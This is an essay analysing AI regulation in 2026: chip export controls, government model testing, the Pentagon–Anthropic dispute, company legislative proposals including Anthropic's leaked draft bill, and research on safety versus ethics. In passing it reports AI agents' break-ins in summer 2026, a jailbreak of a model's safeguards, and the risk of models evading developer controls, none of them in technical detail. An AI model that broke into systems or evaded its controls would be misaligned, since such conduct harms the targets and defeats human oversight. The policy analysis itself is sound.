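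These controls have gaps. The *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), organised by FDD Action, lists smuggling, remote use of chips through the cloud, and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing, so a ban on shipments does not affect it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access the path of least resistance. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would address cloud access.

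### Protecting and testing models

Export controls on chips achieve little if a rival can steal a finished model. A model's weights, its trained parameters, fit on ordinary storage devices. Anyone who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it and can remove the developer's safeguards. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed national security agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, and also to adopt AI faster.

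The government is better placed than private companies to test AI models for weapons dangers, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. A company cannot easily judge whether a model's answer about warhead design is correct, and it may not be allowed to know. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, to assess its models and build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

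Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early access to frontier models, covers only hacking ability. Under the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days and help it choose which trusted partners get the model afterwards. Hospitals, banks and utilities could use that access to find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals have the same tool.

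A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. Developers can also refuse to take part.

The order shows how the two arguments about China conflict. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the White House abandoned it after companies complained. Trump explained that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Even so, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare sees the order and the memorandum as a turn towards caution, which is fair compared with the administration's first months.

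In October, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include the chair of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force coordinates federal work on AI to keep the country's lead and protect Americans. Trump announced it days after AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, and did not say it would have any power to make them comply.

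### The renamed institutes

Treating AI as a security matter has also changed what public bodies study. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a programme that included tests for biased output, invasion of privacy, manipulation and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on "bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal uses of AI, including the creation of child sexual abuse images.

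The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, to look for hidden dangers in foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. The change had begun earlier. Will Knight reported in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* (2025) that new instructions to the institute's outside partners had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", along with earlier requests for work on discriminatory behaviour and labelling synthetic content.

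Both countries therefore dropped mostly work on present harms, especially discrimination. The British institute kept studying loss of control, and its 2026 hacking exercise produced some of the best evidence on the subject. A government can defend this division of labour, since equality regulators already deal with discrimination and few bodies besides the institutes can test a model for weapons knowledge. But those regulators rarely get the access to unreleased models that the institutes have, so if the institutes do not test for bias before release, probably no public body will.

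### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Security powers can also be used against a developer for setting its own limits. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that Anthropic, citing its safety policies, would not let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The White House ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created such supply-chain powers mainly to keep out products that an adversary might sabotage.

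The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. A supplier that can alter or withdraw a model could, in principle, disable it during a military operation. The government also argues that elected leaders and the law, not a company's executives, should decide how the armed forces use a weapon.

Two courts have ruled on the designations, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith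 Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker reason for a designation, which can also keep Anthropic's models out of other contractors' work. Almost every company that provides AI over the internet can change its models, so this ability alone does not set Anthropic apart. The government could answer that a company is more likely to intervene if it has announced which uses it will refuse.

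The June memorandum makes similar disputes more likely because it lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy aims. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but some large-scale surveillance is lawful, including buying personal data, a practice the Congressional Progressive Caucus wants to stop. A developer's voluntary limit on such uses lasts only as long as the company can afford to lose the government's business, so people who want the limit to last need Congress to put it into law.

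### Would regulation cost the United States its lead?

The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) makes the most detailed attack on the China argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

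On the first point, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was still only about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026.

His evidence on innovation is weaker. He cites a US pilot programme in which 67% of participants said a framework for managing AI risk had streamlined their work, but that framework was voluntary. He also cites a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups that entered regulatory "sandboxes". Sandboxes let companies test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed, so their success is partly evidence for lighter regulation.

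Abiri argues that deregulation exposes countries first to cyberattacks, then to many more people having biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 support part of this argument, since a bigger American lead over China would not have stopped them.

The best reply to Abiri is that a short lead can still be valuable. If AI increasingly builds its own successors, a three-month lead could be worth much more later than it is now. A short lead also gives defenders time to repair software before hostile states have equally capable models. And today's narrow gap doesn't prove that a lasting one is impossible, because China has had smuggled chips, rented chips and, at times, legal American ones. Stricter export controls might widen the gap.

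This reply is a strong argument for controlling chips and protecting models, but a weaker one against testing. A developer can keep training its next model while officials test the current one, so testing delays customers and revenue more than research. Thirty days is about a third of a three-month lead, and the 90 days in the abandoned draft would have equalled all of it, but these comparisons exaggerate the harm because research continues during the tests. The China argument is a more serious objection to a licensing system that would stop training for months, unless China accepted similar limits.

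China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, although some scholars think it applies its rules leniently to protect its companies. The argument that regulation would let China get ahead also has little bearing on most harms-focused rules, since requiring a bank to check its hiring software for bias does not delay the training of a frontier model.

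## The rules AI companies propose

Leading AI companies borrow from several of these positions when they ask for regulation. They cite the risk of catastrophe as a reason to test frontier models, and rivalry with China as a reason to keep the rules light. Most would rather have Congress set the rules than 50 state legislatures. They disagree about much else, including whether the government should be able to block a model's release.

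### The companies' case

AI companies most often ask for one national standard. A frontier developer trains a single model for the whole country, so an article in Lawfare argues that a state which regulates training risks changing the product for everyone else. The strictest large state could set the rule for people who never elected its legislature. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of preempting state laws also argue that differing state rules would slow innovation.

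Some supporters say the Constitution already forbids such spillover. That is uncertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California set housing standards for breeding pigs whose offspring are sold as pork in the state, even though farmers raise most of the pigs elsewhere. Lawfare argues that the facts of that case do not apply to AI.

The practical complaint depends on whether state laws conflict or merely add to one another. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company can obey both by reporting within 72 hours. It could not obey both states if one required it to keep records that the other required it to delete. The policy analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt, quoted by Reason, fears that even 50 transparency laws could "make models less legible", but he supports a national one. By contrast, Weinberg, the founder of the search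 engine DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent legislatures come up with independent ideas and address issues that a single regulator would miss.

The companies also point to their expertise. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. Many companies conclude that a law should leave the details to each developer's own safety plan. Regulators do often lack this information, but a regulator that learns everything from the companies cannot easily contradict them. The companies' expertise is therefore a better reason for the government to hire engineers than to leave the decisions to developers.

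Companies value legal certainty because releases are expensive to prepare. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer may find out only after an accident whether a court thinks it was careful enough. A statute that lists the required tests lets the developer plan for them.

Finally, the companies want the rules to cover only the few models that could cause a catastrophe. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, it praised the exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies. A narrow scope spares businesses that pose little catastrophic risk, but it also leaves out most of the harms that concern civil-rights groups, since the software that ranks a bank's job applicants may come from a small firm.

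### OpenAI since 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away from a developer that broke safety standards. He also suggested independent audits.

OpenAI then opposed some state bills. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote against California's SB 1047, an earlier frontier bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate the field. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to give developers relief from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with federal agencies. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", in effect rejecting his own 2023 proposal.

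In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) reviewed each provision in a paper of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan found that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state rules far more fully than how dangerous capabilities would be measured or who would assess them. If Congress enacted a law with that imbalance, state rules could disappear well before anyone had worked out the tests meant to replace them.

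OpenAI's leaders have since grown more cautious about the technology, but they have not become more specific about the law. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September call to slow down. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the essay specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement.

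A cynical explanation of these changes is that supporting licensing carried little risk for OpenAI in 2023, when it led the field and no such law was close to passing, but became riskier once states had written bills with penalties. A more charitable explanation is that the White House was hostile to licensing by 2025, so asking for it would have achieved little. That would explain why OpenAI dropped the request, but not why Altman called approval disastrous.

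### Google, Microsoft, Meta and the investors

In May 2023 Microsoft also proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. It already owned many such data centres and could have met the conditions more easily than a newcomer.

Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It argued that a developer often cannot see or control what its customers do with a model, so it should not automatically be held responsible for their misuse. This would shift responsibility towards deployers, many of which know less about the model than Google does.

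Meta has resisted rules on models more firmly. It opposed SB 1047 partly because it released its best models as open weights at the time. Because nobody can recall downloaded copies, a law that requires a shutdown or holds the developer responsible for altered versions burdens Meta's approach more than OpenAI's.

AI companies responded differently to the voluntary code that the EU published in July 2025 to explain how developers of general-purpose models could comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

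The investors behind Leading the Future, a political group founded in August 2025, have different interests. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, Brockman. Most of the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz funds will never train a frontier model, but broad state regulation of AI or a shortage of open-weight models could still hurt them. The firm therefore wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate its development, and wants Congress to override many state rules. Brockman could consistently back both this group and the November essay, because the essay did not call for a law.

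### How Anthropic came to support binding rules

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from the one OpenAI took between 2023 and 2025. In 2024 it wanted SB 1047 to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" rather than on deciding in advance how to prevent them, according to a letter excerpted in the LessWrong forum discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. That approach relies on lawsuits, so it is subject to the judgment-proof problem.

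By 2025 Anthropic favoured laws requiring AI developers to disclose their safety practices. That spring it told a California working group that the state could require developers to document their safety tests in a "light-touch way". In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July. In September the company endorsed California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and fines them if they break their own commitments. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other frontier companies already did. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic, but it stopped companies from quietly abandoning those practices under pressure.

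Anthropic's support for state laws had limits. After New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that some key definitions were too broad or unclear. Amodei now counts RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped pass.

Amodei's June 2026 essay explains why Anthropic changed its mind. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure, he argues, would produce the evidence for better rules later. He thinks it is now time for those rules, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company restricted in April 2026. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines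 can use them.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published the same month, makes proposals based on this comparison. Its compute threshold, the amount of calculation used in training that triggers legal duties, is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. To be covered, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with no revenue and a $1.2 billion research budget would therefore have duties if its models met the compute threshold, but a university with the same model and a small budget would not.

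These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. Each would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect.

The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, publish a review of it and say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Under the voluntary arrangement with METR in autumn 2026, Anthropic decided what the public could see. The framework would still let companies redact trade secrets, but the evaluator could object.

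Anthropic was less definite about who should be able to block a model, and listed several options. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models or, in extreme cases, restrict those already in use. To prevent abuse of these powers, the law could make the agency go to court first or let it act only on a fixed list of violations.

Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company's framework asked Congress to leave those laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Even then, the federal law should preempt state laws only on functions that Congress had expressly taken over. Complying with the federal rules would not give a developer immunity from lawsuits, so Anthropic was asking for less legal certainty than it could have.

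### The leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. The dispute over the bill is mostly about what would happen when a model looked dangerous.

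Evaluators of AI models would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. A developer could pay for the evaluation of its own model, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found that a new model could help an amateur make a deadly pathogen, and considered the danger imminent, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

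To stop the model, the department would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend the model either, so the developer could release it before the judge ruled.

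The bill would displace state laws on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic had helped to pass. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates more than proposals from companies that oppose regulation usually do. Hashim (2026) collects their objections in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill in the House.

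Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objects to the unlicensed evaluators, predicting that they will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. But Congress created a public board to oversee those auditors in 2002, after Arthur Andersen had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. The draft had no equivalent. The June framework had suggested safeguards including licences, pooled funding, public ratings and random assignment of evaluators to developers.

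Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft would require the judge to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Listing only the harms of blocking could lead a judge to give them extra weight, even though the Commerce Department would surely raise the model's dangers, since they would be the whole point of its case. The judge would also decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, though few judges know much about the dangers of advanced models.

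Calvin's most serious point is that the draft could make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. It would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and replace those powers with a narrow federal one. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, however quickly AI changed.

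None of the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 seems to have come near the thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. That alone would not have ruled out an order, because the test concerns what a model might do next, but the department would have had to show that minor incidents pointed to an imminent disaster. The requirement that a disaster be imminent may exclude more cases than the thresholds do, since a model that gives terrorists useful advice might contribute to an attack two years later.

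Hashim, one of the draft's critics, still thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that weekend that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his reply. The new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino noted that the thresholds came from California law but agreed that it was probably time to revisit them. He promised only more discussion of the blocking power, saying that the bar for using it should be meaningful but not "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed."

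Amodei gave his own account on December 7, after Bullock had written that people must now judge Anthropic by its actions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that Amodei had not read it. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese business news report, he admitted that the team had made two mistakes, packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill and drafting the preemption clause too broadly. He said he had not read the text because the work was not a major effort to pass a bill. He added that Anthropic had promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts since SB 53 became law.

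This account is hard to reconcile with the company's first response. In October a spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." The state campaigns are some evidence that Anthropic wants strong rules, but congressional staff who received the draft had no reason to treat it as an exercise.

Companies often send lawmakers draft text, and lawmakers had asked for this draft, although many people online asked why the head of a private company was designing American law at all. Secrecy is a better ground for complaint, because outside experts found the draft's weaknesses within days of the leak and could have found them earlier. Karpf objects more broadly that, even if Amodei's worries are sincere, the leading AI company should not decide how fast the whole industry moves.

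### Arbitrary government power

Mowshowitz and Hashim both read the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from the government. They may be right, but the company had good reasons to want protection, including the export controls that had taken Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026) reports that the government cited a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was and said that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments." Politico reported that officials and executives had settled the matter in hurried phone calls. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants Congress to replace such abrupt decisions with a legal framework.

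The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, one of which a court found retaliatory, are another reason for concern. An official who can block a release without giving reasons could use the threat alone to persuade a developer to drop its limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, hire a friend of the administration or change how its chatbot discusses the president. Competitors would also have a reason to lobby for a block, because they would benefit from each day a rival's model stayed off the market.

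Court review makes this kind of abuse harder because the government has to state its reasons, produce evidence and defend treating similar companies differently. People who distrust Anthropic should want these protections too, because the government could use the same power against a developer they prefer or in favour of one they fear.

An AI regulator could have the power to suspend a model before a court rules, for, say, 14 days, after which the suspension would end unless a court extended it. In March 2019 the FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX by emergency order after two crashes, without first asking a judge. A mistaken suspension would cost the developer two weeks of revenue, which is less serious than the irreversible damage a mistaken release might do. Anthropic's framework had listed a very similar option for imminent risks, so the company knew of a design that would have addressed both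 risks.

It is also unclear how much protection the draft would have given. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, the administration could have repeated what it did in June, and the bill would have constrained only the more orderly procedure. If the ban on suspensions by other agencies did cover export controls, Anthropic would have been safer, but the government would have lost its fastest way to stop a dangerous model.

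### The November principles

Amodei proposed much stronger rules on November 30, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress. Government agencies, or evaluators they licensed, would test frontier models. Parekh reports that the government would be able to block internal training runs as well as releases, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions. A "speed limit" would restrict how quickly companies could use AI to build the next AI. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

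In September Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to improve their models. He now prefers to block models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards, because a company could then move faster by making its models safer. The new approach also suits companies that sell chips and computing power, since a limit would have reduced demand for both.

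| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 | Principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent evaluators; licensing is an option | Evaluators who register without a licence | Agencies or licensed evaluators |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm thresholds | Dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards |
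| What the government could block | Deployment | Release or use | Release or training |
| Who decides | An agency, possibly through a court | A federal judge | A qualified agency |
| State laws | Narrow preemption, only under a rigorous federal law | Preemption of state frontier rules | Mostly left in place, with federal law as a minimum |

Parekh calls the November version close to a licence to train. It resembles what Altman asked for in 2023, but Altman's essay of the same day proposes nothing like it. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) writes that the proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

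### The Paris Call

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed to much weaker commitments on November 9, 2026, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with six countries, among them France and Canada. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

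Google and Meta did not sign the Call, and neither did the United States or China. Meta had also refused the EU's code, but Google had accepted it, so a general dislike of safety commitments does not explain Google's absence. The Call is voluntary, and a company that signed it can still decide that outside testing is not appropriate for its next model.

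## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many supporters of harms-focused regulation believe that talk of catastrophe makes present harms harder to deal with. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial.

This complaint combines several claims that need different evidence. Catastrophe talk might make the public less worried about discrimination or deepfakes, draw researchers and money away from studying them, or push them out of laws and official codes. Any of these could happen without the others. Voters might stay worried about deepfakes, for example, while officials wrote rules only about biological weapons.

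### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test how talk of existential risk affects public opinion. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Britons and Americans in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a few lines of text. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone.

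Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could easily be due to chance.

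One result did match what critics expected. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some will appear to show an effect by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). When they asked the question again in the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

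These results are good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias. But years of news coverage could affect people differently from five headlines. Participants could also give both kinds of harm the top rating, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose between them. And because the control group read nothing, comparing it with the catastrophe group does not show what the public loses when a story about extinction replaces one about discrimination. Crowding out may matter most among journalists, officials and funders, whom the experiments did not study as groups.

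### Researchers and money

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics could compete for jobs, grants and places at conferences, especially if they form separate communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation using co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 9.5% contained terms from both lists. The rest split almost equally between safety and ethics.

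Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The divide is therefore real, but the difference from chance is modest. Just over half of these authors had also published work that matched both lists, so many researchers don't belong exclusively to one camp.

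Roytburg and Miller also stress how much the connection between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, which suggests that most of this dependence arises because these fields, like many others, have a few very prolific authors.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers by source instead of by keyword. They counted all 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences as ethics, and 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from 35 safety laboratories and researchers as safety. A language model then scored how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. It scored 95.4% of the papers low on both. Only 59 papers engaged with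 the other field and combined its concerns with their own, while 32 mainly attacked it. Only 1.48% of ethics papers were attacks, though this was about four times the share among safety papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their method cannot show intent. Hiring discrimination may be irrelevant to a paper on protecting a model from corrupted training data. The scores are also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the researchers' own scores and the scoring model's was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores.

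The two fields still share many problems. Both study how to explain a model's outputs, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, and how to prevent misuse. They also overlap when a safety measure itself discriminates. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model against marginalised groups. Silva and co-author Serena Oduro found several papers on similar problems, especially for speakers of African American English. All of these papers presented the harm as a matter of ethics. A safety team that never reads such work could cause the harm without noticing.

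None of this shows that one field has grown at the other's expense. Silva and Oduro's count of papers at ten conferences is better evidence. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. But ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, and their share rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Their share fell to 4.2% at the large technical conferences, though, and ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety. Few safety papers were about catastrophe. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt mainly with keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, though safety researchers publish much of their work outside conferences.

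Whether safety has overtaken ethics depends on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow one, based on AI companies' safety frameworks, while Roytburg and Miller included most work on making models robust and explainable. Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications on 4,317 papers that appeared in both studies. Their method classified 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27.3% of the safety papers as safety. It put most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning.

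The claim about money is the least tested, because the studies did not track funding. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that ethics researchers see existential risk as taking money from their work, while some people on the other side dispute that there is an imbalance. The two sides also disagree about whether more money for one field must mean less for the other. That probably depends on the funder. A donor who worries about extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic research, in which case ethics loses nothing, but a university with one vacant post has to choose between the two fields.

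### The EU's list of compulsory risks

The clearest test of the claim about law is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the voluntary code explains how they can comply. Independent experts led the drafting, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society.

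The first draft, published in November 2024, named six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, listed only four risks that developers always had to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*).

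The drafters had moved discrimination to a secondary list of risks, which they had also changed from "additional" to "optional". That list covered risks to privacy and freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It included major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure as well, so it mixed present harms with large-scale ones.

The difference between the lists had practical effects. For each compulsory risk, a developer had to define levels of danger, including one it would treat as unacceptable. The draft also required independent assessments, but the assessors only had to examine the risks the developer had identified. A developer that left out discrimination could therefore pass an outside assessment that never considered it.

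The drafters acknowledged that the optional risks were serious but thought they were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The digital-rights group CDT Europe answered this law by law in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025):

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and a system can use a powerful model without counting as high-risk.
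- Regulators were still working out how the EU's data-protection law applies to models.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies designated as gatekeepers and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

Suppose the firm that makes the bank's hiring tool builds it on a general-purpose model. The firm has to check its product for bias but cannot retrain the model. Under the third draft, the model's developer did not have to tell the firm what it had done about bias in the training data. CDT is right that this leaves a gap, although the firm could still test the finished tool and choose another model.

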